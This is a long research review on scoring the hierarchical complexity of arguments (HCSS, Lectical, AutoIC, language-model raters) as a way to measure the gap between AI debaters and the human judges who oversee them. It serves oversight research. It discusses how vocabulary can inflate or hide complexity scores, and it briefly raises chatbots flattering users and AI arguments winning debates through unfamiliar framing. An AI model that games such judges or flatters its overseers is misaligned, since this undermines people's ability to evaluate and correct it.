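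Dawson compared Kohlberg stage scores with hierarchical complexity scores for 637 moral-judgement interviews and found a correlation of .88. *Layers of Structure* reports that agreement was best from the formal order to the metasystematic, the range that matters most for adult overseers. There, the two systems agreed within half an order in 84% to 89% of cases, compared with about 52% expected by chance. At the concrete and abstract orders, they agreed in only 50% to 61%. Dawson attributes the poor agreement to Kohlberg's lower stages, which is plausible. Kohlberg's youngest interviewees were 10, about the age at which abstractions first appear, so he had little material from which to describe simpler reasoning. People at his lower stages also tended to receive more scattered scores.

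Dawson, Xie and Wilson (2003), in *Domain-general and domain-specific developmental assessments*, asked whether the two systems measure one trait or two. They scored 378 interviews with both and fitted a Rasch-type model that allowed for two separate traits. The estimated correlation between the traits was .92, which they took as evidence that both systems mainly measure hierarchical complexity.

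The .92 is a *disattenuated* correlation, meaning an estimate of what the correlation would be if neither score contained any error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If both reliabilities are .92, an observed correlation of .85 becomes about .92 after correction. The correction makes sense for testing whether two traits are the same, but anyone using the scores to measure a gap has to work with the uncorrected scores.

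Another comparison used interviews with 152 engineering students, a group much closer to the people who might oversee an AI system. Dawson scored the interviews with the HCSS, the LAAS (a computer system built to reproduce HCSS ratings) and William Perry's scheme, which traces how students move from expecting authorities to supply right answers to making their own commitments under uncertainty. According to the abstract in Lectica's *Articles & media*, the HCSS and Perry's scheme agreed about as well as two raters usually do when they use the same scheme. This is better evidence than the life-span correlations because the sample included no small children, whose scores could inflate the agreement. The LAAS results add little because the LAAS learned from HCSS ratings.

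### How independent is this evidence?

All these systems grew out of the same earlier work. In *Reflective Judgment*, King and Kitchener (2004) describe a related model of how people justify beliefs about controversial questions. They list Piaget, Kohlberg, Perry, Loevinger, and the team of Harvey, Hunt and Schroder as influences. Integrative complexity also builds on that team's work. Researchers who learned from the same books and expect the same sequence will probably build scales that agree.

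The researchers overlap as well. Dawson led or co-wrote all the HCSS comparisons above. In the study of eight raters, the two who represented the older systems had both studied with Kohlberg and helped develop those systems. They also scored from the underlying principles rather than the manuals, which Dawson admits may have made their ratings more formal than usual. Even so, they agreed only moderately with the HCSS raters. Pairs from the two groups agreed within half an order 71.4% of the time on average, and one pair did so only 42% of the time.

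The HCSS raters also tended to score higher than the Kohlberg-trained raters. Their average scores were higher for 57% of the passages and lower for 19%, and Dawson puts the overall difference at about half an order. Scoring an AI's argument with one system and the judge's text with the other could therefore create a false gap of about half an order, or hide a real one of that size.

Other teams have found support for the general idea of ordered stages. In the Defining Issues Test, people rank ready-made statements typical of Kohlberg's stages, and *Stages of moral judgment development* reports a statistical analysis of 55,319 cases in which the order of the stages fitted the theory well. Ludlow, Warner and colleagues (2026), at Boston College, used Rasch methods to develop two parallel tests of how college students make sense of experience, one set at school and one in the family, each with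 scenarios designed to become steadily more complex. These results make it less likely that the sequence is an invention of one research group. But neither team asked raters to score free text for hierarchical complexity, so neither result shows that outsiders could reproduce Dawson's scores. In a good replication, newly trained raters with no link to Dawson or Commons would score a set of adult texts, and researchers would compare those scores with the developers'.

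### Complexity, schooling and fluency

Education is the most obvious rival explanation for differences in complexity scores. In *The shape of development* (2005), Dawson's team analysed the moral reasoning of 747 people and found that both age and education predicted complexity well in childhood, but education was the better predictor from late adolescence on. Sex made little difference after they controlled for education.

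The overall correlation between education and complexity scores has at least two possible explanations. School and university may teach people to coordinate more ideas, or they may teach people to write in the abstract, well-connected prose that raters associate with complex reasoning. It would help to know whether people with the same education but different complexity scores also differ in how well they judge arguments.

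A degree is only a rough guide to how someone will reason. In *Helping Your Students Develop Critical Thinking Skills*, Lynch and Wolcott divide work on open-ended problems into four steps that correspond to the upper stages of King and Kitchener's model. The first step is to recognise that a problem has no single correct answer and to identify the relevant information. They report that most final-year undergraduates can do this but struggle with the later steps, such as interpreting the evidence from several points of view. In an introductory master's course, more than 10% of students did not consistently manage even the first step.

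Verbal ability is a second rival explanation for the scores, and the best evidence on it concerns reflective judgement rather than hierarchical complexity. Researchers followed 59 adolescents and young adults for two years, testing their reflective judgement and verbal aptitude. The older groups reasoned at higher stages, even after the researchers statistically controlled for verbal aptitude. That counts against the idea that stage scores measure only vocabulary. But the sample was small, and controlling for aptitude cannot rule out that raters score fluent speakers more generously.

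Length is harder to separate from complexity because the finer scoring rules partly reward it. Phases 11:3 and 11:4 require well-elaborated systems, and a writer can't elaborate several systems in three sentences. The problem is smaller for whole orders, since a list of abstract assertions scores 9 however long it is. But a concise writer could easily score a quarter or half an order below a long-winded one whose reasoning is no more complex. One could test this by asking people to cut their own answers in half without dropping any step of the reasoning, then having raters who don't know about the cuts score both versions.

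Some studies have also compared the scores with outside measures of understanding. In a study of ninth graders, Dawson found that students who could not yet relate one abstraction to another, as order 10 requires, had much more difficulty learning the concept of energy. This is encouraging, but the result is partly built into the analysis, because Dawson had already concluded that understanding energy requires arguments of that form. Mines, King and colleagues found in *Stages of Intellectual Development and Associated Critical Thinking Skills in College Students* that students at higher stages of reflective judgement also had better critical thinking skills.

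Reading comprehension is the outcome closest to a judge's job. According to Lectica's summary, LaRusso and colleagues, including Dawson, found in 2016 that complex reasoning, academic language and the ability to take other people's perspectives all helped predict how well students did on a test of deep reading comprehension. A judge has to understand an argument before finding the flaw in it, so this result bears on oversight more directly than another correlation with Kohlberg's stages would. But it doesn't show that people with lower scores make worse decisions about which argument to believe.

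### One person, several levels

Even if a text has a reliable score, measuring the complexity gap also requires a score for a person, and people do not always reason at the same level.

Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning had its own structure, distinct from logical reasoning, and other psychologists have argued that development in different subjects involves different processes. Dawson replies that complexity scores and subject-specific scores share over 80% of their variance, so after allowing for measurement error, there is little left for separate structures to explain.

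But much of this evidence comes from scoring the same interview twice. Agreement between two systems on one text about morality doesn't show whether the speaker would reason at the same level about flood insurance. A better test used a different interview for each scoring system: Kohlberg's on moral dilemmas, one on good education scored with the HCSS, and one on the good life scored with a system designed for that subject. *Layers of Structure* reports corrected correlations of .90 to .97 between them, so people who reasoned complexly about one subject tended to do so about the others. However, all three interviews were about values, which everybody has had some practice reasoning about. None of them required the specialised knowledge that an engineer has and a town councillor may lack.

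People also vary within a single subject. Lynch and Wolcott say that a student's performance typically spans two adjacent levels on their scale and very rarely two that are not adjacent. Each stage of the reflective judgement model corresponds roughly to one order in Fischer's sequence, so a person's ordinary variation can be about as large as the gap an overseer might want to detect. Averaging over many arguments would describe a judge more reliably, but it would not show which end of their range they will be at when a particular debate begins.

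Fischer attributes much of the variation to how much support people get. A person's *functional* level is the level at which they usually perform without help, and their *optimal* level is the highest they reach in good conditions, for example when someone has just reminded them of the key ideas. On this view, neither level is the "real" one. The councillor might treat the objection about new houses as a minor drawback when she reads it alone one evening, but understand exactly how it changes the savings figure when a colleague draws it on a whiteboard the next morning.

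A researcher would therefore have to measure judges under the conditions they will work in. An unaided interview could exaggerate the gap for someone who will have a colleague's help, and a carefully supported test could hide it for someone who will have to read forty arguments alone in an afternoon. A score that depends on conditions is less convenient than a fixed number for each person, but it is also more hopeful, because it is easier to change judges' working conditions than to change the judges themselves.

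### Weak evidence at the top

Advanced AI systems are most likely to cause trouble with arguments near the top of the scale, where there is the least evidence from humans. Dawson's team found six orders in the reasoning of those 747 people, the highest being metasystematic. *Layers of Structure* calls orders 13 and 14 of the Commons model hypothetical. A rater would have almost no human examples to compare with an AI argument that belonged at order 13.

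Similar doubts exist in neighbouring fields. Jordan, who has followed research on ego development and hierarchical complexity for several decades, argues in Jordan and Murray's *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* that the most immediate problem with models that put human meaning-making on a single path is how theorists conceive of the late stages. Late-stage scores are also disputed in STAGES, Terri O'Fallon's system for scoring completed sentences. Its defenders say in *A Response to Critiques of the STAGES Developmental Model* that its scores closely matched those of Cook-Greuter's established system up to a stage called Strategist. Above that stage, data were scarce and the scoring methods differed, so O'Fallon used other statistics, and the defenders report strong agreement between raters. This agreement answers the charge that the high scores are arbitrary, but it does not show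 that they measure a further stage of the same development, since raters can learn to apply almost any clear rule consistently.

It is also unclear whether raters can accurately score reasoning more complex than their own. No study appears to have measured the raters' own level of reasoning and checked whether they make more mistakes on texts above it. Agreement between raters does not rule out this problem, because four raters who all reason at order 11 might all miss the principle that unites two systems in an order 12 argument and score it 11.

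Unlike ordinary readers, raters have a manual, worked examples and as much time as they need, and they can look separately for a first system, a second system and a statement that connects them. Recognising these parts may well be easier than thinking of them. But the hardest decision at order 12 is whether the connecting statement really organises the two systems or is only a motto, and a rater who doesn't understand the connection can't decide this from a checklist. Such a rater could give a 12 to an impressive slogan and an 11 to a real integration in plain words.

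## Can a computer do the scoring?

Few people are trained to score hierarchical complexity, and AI systems can write arguments much faster than those people can read them. Using the complexity gap routinely would therefore require a computer to do most of the scoring. A program that follows fixed rules also gives the same text the same score every time. It is harder to write one that scores the structure of an argument rather than the kind of words that usually come with it.

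### Scoring by vocabulary

Dawson and the measurement specialist Mark Wilson described an early scoring program, the Lexical Abstraction Assessment System, in *The LAAS* (2004). The program relies on people using different words when they reason at higher orders, and has no rules for finding claims, reasons or links between variables. There is good reason to expect the words to differ, because once people have worked out how a payment changes behaviour, they can call it an "incentive", which lets them use the whole relation as one piece of a larger argument.

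Dawson and Wilson started with 1,014 texts that human raters had already scored, and split them into training and test halves. For each order, they listed the words in the training texts at that order and removed any that also appeared at lower orders. For example, if "damage" and "precaution" appear in order 10 texts, they can't be on the order 11 list, but "incentive" can be if it first appears at order 11.

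The program then calculates how much of a text's vocabulary comes from each list:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{distinct words in the text that are on the list}}{\text{distinct words in the text}}$$

If a text has a vocabulary of 250 words and 30 of them are on the list, its density is 12%. The program also measures mean word length, which rose with each order in Dawson and Wilson's data, from 4.78 letters to 5.25, 5.82 and 6.42. The increase is only about half a letter per order, and a few long words could raise the mean of a short text by that much.

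The last step is *discriminant analysis*, a statistical method that finds the weighted sums of measurements that best separate groups whose members are already known. Here the groups are the texts that human raters placed at each level. The program calculates the same sums for a new text and assigns it to the group it most resembles. Word order doesn't affect the score, so an essay would get the same score if its words were sorted alphabetically.

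Even so, the program agreed well with human raters. In Dawson and Wilson's main result, its scores fell within a third of an order of the human scores more than 80% of the time. The texts spanned six orders and came from people aged about four to adulthood. As with the human raters, some of this agreement is due to chance. Random scores would come that close about 16% of the time over the full range, and about 44% over the narrower range of most adults.

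The headline figure combines the training and test halves, but only the test half gives a fair estimate of accuracy. Every word in an order 11 training text either appears at a lower order or goes on the order 11 list, so the training texts have high densities partly because the lists came from them. Suppose one speaker at order 11 talks about sailing and nobody at a lower order does. "Spinnaker" then goes on the list and raises that speaker's density, but it doesn't help score a new text about flood insurance.

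### A dictionary of meanings

Lectica, Dawson's organisation, now does all its scoring with a later program, the Computerized Lectical Assessment System (CLAS), under human oversight. CLAS uses a dictionary of words and short phrases. With help from data and algorithms, analysts assign each item to a phase of the Lectical Scale, which is a quarter of a level. They aim for the lowest phase at which the item's simplest meaning is likely to be useful. This should give some protection against inflated scores from long words with simple meanings. "Municipality", for example, should earn little credit if its simplest meaning is "town".

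The dictionary shows how a concept develops. At phase 9b, for example, "evidence" means something the speaker knows is true. At 9d, it means more or less proven facts that can persuade others. By 10b, it means information from different kinds of research that people need to evaluate before using it in an argument. More than 5,000 of the dictionary's terms relate to evidence.

However, writers at 9b and 10b can both use the word "evidence", so the program has to distinguish them by their other words and phrases. Someone who has picked up phrases like "weigh the evidence" from official reports could look the same to the program as someone who knows how to weigh it. This is the problem of mottos again, except that a human rater can read the next paragraph to see whether the writer weighs any evidence.

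Lectica says that CLAS draws on human analysis of more than 50,000 assessments and is "way more accurate than human scorers", but it gives no figures for the accuracy claim. It is also unclear what accuracy would be measured against, since the scores that the program reproduces came from human analysis. The claim could make sense if it means that CLAS comes closer to the average of many raters than a single rater does, but then CLAS would also reproduce any mistake that most raters make. Lectica also calls the scoring "entirely objective", which is true only of how the program applies the dictionary, because people decide where every item goes.

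### One argument in two vocabularies

In most human writing, abstract vocabulary and complex structure go together, which is why counting words works as well as it does. The weakness appears when they come apart. Here again is the order 10 argument against the flood wall:

> The town should not build the wall. If people feel protected, they take fewer precautions, and the fewer precautions they take, the more damage a flood does when it gets through.

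The same argument can use more abstract vocabulary:

> The municipality should not build the barrier. People take fewer precautions when they feel protected, so a flood that exceeds the barrier's capacity does more damage.

Both versions link the same variables in the same order, so a rater who follows Dawson's rules should score both of them 10.

The inputs to a word-based score change a great deal. Mean word length rises from 4.6 letters to 6.6, a bigger increase than the one between the lowest and highest of Dawson and Wilson's four averages. Density probably rises too. Suppose the order 11 list includes "perceived", "precautionary", "severity" and "capacity", but none of the words in the original. The density for that list would rise from 0 out of 24 distinct words to 4 out of 23, or about 17%. In the discriminant analysis, both changes would move the text towards a higher order. (The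 real lists may contain different words, and two sentences are far too little text for a dependable score, but the same rewriting could continue for pages.)

A computer could also make the opposite mistake and underrate a complex argument because its words are short. The order 12 version of the flood-wall argument, for example, uses mostly short words to describe engineers who assume that the town stays the same and planners who assume that the river does.

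| Argument | Order under the rules | Mean word length, all words | Mean word length, each word once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions, plain words | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Precautions, abstract words | 10 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Engineers and planners | 12 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

A program that scored by word length alone would rank the reworded order 10 argument well above the order 12 one. For oversight, underrating the order 12 argument is the more dangerous mistake. When a program underrates a complex argument written in plain words, nobody gets a warning, and the judge may feel confident because every sentence was easy to read. Overrating pompous prose wastes someone's time checking an argument that the judge understood.

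No one appears to have published this test for the LAAS, CLAS or any other developmental scoring program, though it would not be difficult to run. Researchers could write arguments at several orders, with a plain and an abstract version of each. Trained raters would score the texts without knowing which were paired, to confirm that both versions of an argument had the same order. The program would then score the same texts. If it measures structure, its scores should differ between orders but hardly at all between the two versions of one argument.

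### Counting phrases for integrative complexity

Researchers on integrative complexity have tested their programs more openly. The best known is *AutoIC*, which its developers evaluated most fully in *Validating automated integrative complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020). The program's dictionary has more than 3,500 root words and phrases in 13 categories, which earn different numbers of points depending on how likely they are to signal complexity.

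A paragraph starts with a score of 1. The phrase "on the other hand" adds 2 points because people rarely use it without distinguishing two views. Further phrases of this kind can't raise the score above 3. As in human scoring, a higher score requires signs of integration, such as the phrases "proportional to" or "integrated with".

The program can copy this rule without recognising differentiation or integration. It would give "The wall is too expensive. On the other hand, it is also ugly" a 3 for the phrase "on the other hand", but human scorers don't count two reasons for the same opinion as differentiation. A human scorer should count "More houses make people want a higher wall, and a higher wall brings more houses" as integration, because the two causes affect each other, but it contains no obvious phrase for the program to find.

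AutoIC agrees with experts much more closely on whole documents than on single paragraphs. In the developers' first nine datasets, its scores correlated .82 with expert scores for whole documents, but only .46 for single paragraphs, and .41 for paragraphs the developers had not used to develop it. In later studies, the paragraph correlations ranged from .46 to .53. A correlation of .46 means that the program accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the experts' scores. The paragraph figures are the relevant ones for debates, because a single paragraph can decide a debate. They are still much higher than the .14 correlation between expert scores and the "complexity" score from a popular general-purpose text analyser, which some researchers have used to measure integrative complexity.

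Conway and colleagues ran five more validity tests. In one, fourteen classic works of philosophy averaged 2.60, compared with 2.10 for State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for more than 37,000 essays by members of the public. In another, they compared Donald Trump's side of three 2016 presidential debates with 51 long passages from the philosophers. AutoIC scored the philosopher higher in all 153 comparisons. A rival program by Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), which relies more on machine learning, did so in 51.

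The second comparison is less decisive than it sounds because it depends on only three debate transcripts. The rival program gives only whole-number scores, and it gave every philosophical work a 3. The researchers counted ties as failures, so its 51 successes out of 153 mean that it scored one debate below 3 and the other two at 3 or above.

It is also an easy test, because Kant and a presidential candidate differ in subject, century, audience and vocabulary. A program that measured only word length would probably tell them apart. Replicating earlier studies is a harder test. Human scorers had found that counselling sessions with smokers who went on to quit were 0.74 standard deviations less complex than sessions with those who tried and failed. AutoIC found a difference of 0.77 in the same paragraphs. It did less well with the finding that presidents' speeches become simpler over their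 first term. AutoIC found a drop of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with the original 0.33, and did not find a related pattern involving electoral success. Conway and colleagues point out that AutoIC scored all the speeches while the human scorers had read only a small sample, so the original finding may have been wrong.

There is also some evidence that phrase counts can predict performance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that, in earlier comparisons, one of AutoIC's subscores, calculated from forecasters' written reasons for their forecasts, was among the strongest predictors of their accuracy. Such a score could be useful even if it isn't a pure measure of structure, though forecasters who knew about it could start adding the phrases it counts.

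Dictionary programs generally assume that each word contributes to the score independently and that the contributions add up. *Enhancing Theory Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass box Machine Learning* examines the errors of such programs on social media comments and concludes that dropping this assumption offers the most room for improvement. One would expect this if complexity lies in how ideas relate to each other. Combining the dictionaries with machine learning that people can inspect worked about as well as training a classifier on the full text.

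### Language models as raters

A language model processes words in context, so it could in principle follow the structure of an argument. Bronlet (2025), in *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, tried this with STAGES, O'Fallon's system for scoring completed sentences. Bronlet asked GPT-4o whether each sentence concerns concrete things, abstractions or awareness itself; whether its focus is individual or collective; and whether it is active or passive. Together, the three answers determine the sentence's level. Bronlet took the median of ten runs because the model's answers varied a little.

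On 58 test sentences, the model's levels agreed with experts' levels with a weighted kappa of .78 (95% confidence interval .67 to .89). The experts had used a different scoring framework from the model, which may explain some of the disagreement. Bronlet focused more on groups than on single sentences, so also drew 5,000 random sets of ten sentences and compared the average scores. Kappa for the averages was lower, at .71, although Bronlet presents the aggregated scores as robust.

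This is surprising at first, because averaging usually cancels errors. The reason is probably in how Bronlet formed the sets. With squared distances, weighted kappa for two scorers *x* and *y* is the same as

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Averaging ten randomly chosen sentences shrinks the random errors and the real differences between sentences equally, so the covariance and both variances fall together. Any consistent difference between the scorers, $\bar{x} - \bar{y}$, stays the same size and therefore has a larger effect on kappa. If the model scored higher or lower than the experts by only about 0.15 standard deviations, kappa would fall from .78 to .71. Rounding the averages to half levels would reduce it further.

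Averaging ten sentences by the same person could work much better, because the average would preserve real differences between people. Bronlet's random sets ignored who had written each sentence, so they don't test this. The confidence interval for the averages (.69 to .72) is also misleadingly narrow, because all 5,000 sets reuse the same 58 sentences.

Bronlet's instructions to the model also bring back the vocabulary problem. One of their examples of the highest category is "Reality is shaped by our perceptions", which Dawson's raters would probably call a motto. The instructions also list collective words to look for, including "bus" and "train". A language model that follows them is partly scoring by matching words to a list, as a dictionary-based program does.

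Better instructions might not be enough. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 small language models as they graded English essays. They copied good essays, spoiling one thing in each copy, such as the grammar or the vocabulary. By comparing a model's internal activity on the originals and the copies, they found a pattern for each criterion. They then strengthened these patterns one at a time. If the model graded each criterion separately, strengthening the grammar pattern should have raised the score of an essay with spoiled grammar more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did. The matching pattern's advantage was less than 2% of the effect, and the spelling and punctuation pattern was the strongest overall.

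The result was about the same in the seven models that agreed best with human graders, so good agreement doesn't show that a model is applying the criteria in its instructions. A model told to score structure and ignore vocabulary could agree well with Dawson's raters without doing either. But the models Huang and colleagues studied had at most about 10 billion parameters and weren't trained to follow instructions. Current frontier models may be better at keeping the criteria apart.

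A language model's score can also depend on different features than a word counter's. In *What is Good?* (2026), a model's ratings of literary quality fell most when the researchers degraded the sentence structure, and vocabulary mattered much less. A model like that might give the two versions of the precautions argument similar scores. It might also overrate elaborate sentences, even though a sentence with four subordinate clauses can contain only one abstraction.

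*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers. The models agreed with human scorers less on reading questions, which depend more on meaning, than on science questions. How well human scorers agreed on a question did not predict how well the models did on it, so the high agreement between Dawson's raters doesn't guarantee that a language model would score the same texts well. Hardy advises readers to rely on the direction of these effects and not their size, and many of the models in the analysis are far behind current ones.

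Hardy also gave ChatGPT the same piece of schoolwork twice, changing one word in the description of the pupil. ChatGPT scored the work 1 out of 2 when the pupil was described as "White" and 0 when the pupil was described as "Black". This is only one comparison, but it is a good reason to hide the author's identity from any automated scorer, including whether the author is a person or an AI.

The study closest to the vocabulary test is more encouraging. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied a system that scores students' answers to questions about workplace and social dilemmas. They had a language model reword each of 545 answers at several reading levels while keeping its meaning. One answer, about two friends who disagree over how to run a group project, scored 4.6 out of 5 both at a seventeen-year-old's reading level and at a young child's.

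Across all the answers, the average score was 2.89 at the lowest reading level and 3.22 at the highest, a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Sophisticated wording therefore still raised scores somewhat, unless the simplest versions, which were also shorter, had lost some content. Padding the answers mostly didn't raise their scores, and repeating a whole answer lowered its score slightly, whereas older programs had often rewarded repetition. Adding one memorised sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised scores a little. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. The system scores social and professional skills, so the result doesn't carry over directly to scoring complexity.

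The design of their system may be more useful than the result. Its language model looks for particular features in an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a disagreement, and a simple statistical formula weights those features to produce the score. A developmental scorer could similarly have a language model list the variables in an argument and the links between them, then use a fixed rule to turn that list into an order. Both versions of the precautions argument should produce the same list, as long as the model treats "take fewer precautions" and "reduced precautionary behaviour" as the same thing. A human rater could also check the list, which is not possible with a bare score.

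## What happens when the scales are applied to machine text?

No study appears to have published hierarchical complexity, Lectical or integrative complexity scores for AI-written arguments. The lack of integrative complexity scores is odd, because AutoIC could score thousands of AI-written paragraphs with little effort. Researchers have mostly applied related scales, such as Kegan's and Kohlberg's, to models' answers to psychological tests and moral dilemmas. The fullest of these studies is by Xiao and colleagues, who gave their 20-item sentence-completion test to imaginary people, real people and language models.

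### One test, three kinds of author

Nobody had a large set of completed tests with known stages, so Xiao and colleagues made one. They took 23 descriptions of people from the literature on adult development, each labeled with a Kegan stage, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the test in character. The characters included a perfectionist leader and several college students. Gemini took the test six times as each character, producing 138 completed tests. Twelve language models then assigned a stage to each test.

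Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2) gave the intended label every time. The weakest, Mistral 3 Large, did so 48.6% of the time. Two human raters scored 46 of the tests and agreed closely (weighted kappa = .927). They matched the intended label in only 65.2% of cases, but were never off by more than half a stage. Most of their misses were on characters between two stages.

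The perfect scores do not establish that the models read the answers better than the human raters did, because the models may just have shared Gemini's idea of what each stage sounds like. The intended label records the stage Gemini was trying to imitate, and Gemini was also one of the three perfect raters. The other two were probably trained on much the same published material about Kegan, so if Gemini signalled each stage with stock signs from that material, they would have recognised them. The human raters had only a basic grounding in the theory and a short guide. The 138 tests also covered only 23 characters, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

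The second experiment used 83 real people from 19 countries, about 80% of whom used chatbots daily. Three human raters scored each person's answers. All three agreed on 23 people, two agreed on 52, and all three gave different labels for the other 8. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters, was .31. It counts a half-stage difference as complete disagreement, so it gives a lower figure than weighted kappa, which ranged from .49 to .81 across pairs of raters.

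Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the imaginary people. On the real ones, the model label matched the human label exactly in 46.3% of cases and came within half a stage in 82.9%, with a weighted kappa of .49. Random labels in the same proportions as the human ones would match exactly about 26% of the time and come within half a stage about 65% of the time, so the 82.9% is less reassuring than it seems. Part of the drop comes from disagreement among the human raters, which limits how consistently anyone can match their labels. But the models' agreement with the human consensus was only about as high as the agreement between the two human raters who agreed least, even though a consensus should be easier to match than a single rater.

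In the third experiment, 29 language models took the test as themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each model three times, and no human rater checked the ratings. It rated 15 of the models, including itself, at stage 4. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one to get a 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got a 2. Leading models averaged 3.97, compared with 3.55 for smaller and faster ones, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones.

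Gemini gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 2 based on one-word answers such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate". These answers followed the instructions, which allowed single words and asked for the first thought that came to mind. In their guide, Xiao and colleagues told human raters to be less confident about very brief answers, whereas Gemini gave them a low stage. Some of the rise in scores over time may therefore reflect longer answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini described DeepSeek R1's answers as concise and still gave them a 4.

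A stage 4 on this test doesn't translate into order 11, because Lectica's comparison table leaves out sentence-completion tests.

Xiao and colleagues also had participants ask their usual chatbot to infer their stage from past conversations, a shortcut that an overseer might find attractive. For the 69 people with complete data, the chatbots' ratings averaged 4.15, compared with 3.67 when human raters scored the same people's questionnaires and 3.53 when models did. Agreement between the chatbots and the human raters was close to zero (kappa .022), and 40.6% of the paired ratings were at least a full stage apart.

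Xiao and colleagues mainly blame the medium, arguing that people look more self-directed in chat than on a questionnaire. But the rater also changed, from two chosen models with a fixed prompt to each person's own chatbot. That chatbot may flatter its user, and its record of the conversation includes its own contributions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but any of them would rule out estimating a judge's level from chat logs for now.

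### Moral stages and reasoning tests

Scores on Kohlberg's scale are even higher. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put six moral dilemmas to 13 models and had other language models score more than 600 answers. The scoring models placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6, where people reason from social contracts or universal principles. The paper's rough figure for humans is 20%, with about half of people at Stage 4, which emphasises law and social order. Even the model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17.

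Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think that training models to give acceptable answers has taught them to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally comes first. Their best evidence is that the semantic density and syntactic complexity of an answer predicted a high stage fairly well, with correlations of .61 and .55, while its coherence added nothing once those were known. If the stages measured reasoning, one would expect coherence to matter more than sentence structure.

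Their other arguments are weaker. Each model scored about the same on every dilemma, which they take as a sign that it was not responding to the particular problem. But two answers at the same stage can have entirely different content, and people who reason complexly about one question of values tend to do so about others. They also found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted Stage 3 or 4. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can refuse to steal a drug for fear of prison or out of respect for a social contract, so the choice alone has no clear stage.

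There is also a circularity, which Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. A rating guide in *EMNLP* (2025), a study of language models as teachers, describes Stage 6 as reasoning based on justice and human dignity. Developers train models to respect both, so a model could score high on this scale just by mentioning them. Hierarchical complexity should be less vulnerable to this, because "We must respect human dignity" is a single abstraction and stays near order 9 under Dawson's rules until the writer relates it to something else. For the same reason, a "Stage 6" rating in these results does not imply order 12.

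Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave four chatbots the Defining Issues Test ten times each. All four mostly preferred the ready-made statements typical of Stages 5 and 6, though Claude 4.1 did so less than its predecessor, Claude 4. The chatbots wrote no arguments for this test, and picking a principled statement from a list is easier than writing a principled argument.

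*Species of Mind* (2025) compared four models with adolescents and university students on an 85-item reasoning test. The test has right answers, so a model can't score well on vocabulary alone. Its five levels run from spotting a single relation to judging what a piece of evidence can establish. ChatGPT scored 90.4%, Gemini 87.9%, Grok 78.0% and DeepSeek 66.1%, while the university students averaged 69.6%. The models' scores fell as the task level rose, as people's do. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring stage as the Commons model does, and it is fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 could perform many of the operations themselves.

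The exceptions matter when putting people and models on one scale. The study included a shape puzzle that eight-year-olds solve almost perfectly. The models did badly on it when they received it as a PDF, but ChatGPT and Gemini got every item right when the researchers presented it differently. This shows that an item's difficulty can depend on who is attempting it, in which case no single difficulty *b* works for both groups. On a Rasch scale, the PDF result would wrongly imply that a model with university-level mathematics reasons below the level of a child.

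The moral questions in *Species of Mind* also produced a very different result from Kasat and colleagues' 86%. Given several reasons for approving of a citizen who reported a planned crime, the models chose protecting an innocent person's property over everyone's duty to observe moral rules. The same kind of system can therefore look principled when it writes freely and practical when it picks from a list, so a claim about a model's "moral stage" means little without a description of the test.

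### The form of AI arguments

Studies of how AI arguments are built come closer to what a debate judge would read. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 AI essays with 1,375 by school pupils, on car-free cities and the US Electoral College. A language model extracted each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, objections and replies. The AI and pupils' essays had almost the same average score for "cognitive depth" (5.16 and 5.09), but the AI essays' main claims were much more common, scoring about a fifth as high for rarity as the pupils'.

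The matching depth scores don't show that the two groups wrote at the same order, because the depth measure mostly adds up horizontal complexity. An essay gets up to 3 points for having claims, reasons and evidence (or an answered objection), another point for each objection it answers, and up to 1 more for the proportion of objections it answers. A flat list of five objections, each with a reply, would score 9. The order 11 case against the flood wall would score about 2, because it has claims and reasons but no separate objection or evidence.

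The similarity also came partly from how the AI essays were generated and selected. The models were given three pupils' essays as examples, and the original dataset includes only about 10% of the AI essays, filtered to resemble the pupils' writing. The extraction also depended on which model was used. When Inoshita and colleagues repeated the analysis with three different models, the depth scores correlated at only .43 on average. This is a problem for any scorer that relies on a language model's list of variables and links, because the score depends on that list being accurate.

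The finding about ordinary claims looks better supported. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports that in a collection of New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asking the models for diverse answers helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the main arguments people had made. Familiarity helps a judge, so an AI's commonplace argument may be easier to judge than its order suggests. This advantage might disappear in debate, where an unfamiliar argument could help a system win.

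AI arguments also tend to look well made. Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Argues Differently*, studied replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Replies from three language models were closer than the human replies to a textbook idea of a good argument, in that they were cogent, justified, respectful and positive in tone. They also used a narrower range of words. A simple classifier could use these differences to tell the two apart. This complicates the usual advice to hide the author's identity from raters, since an experienced rater might work it out from the text.

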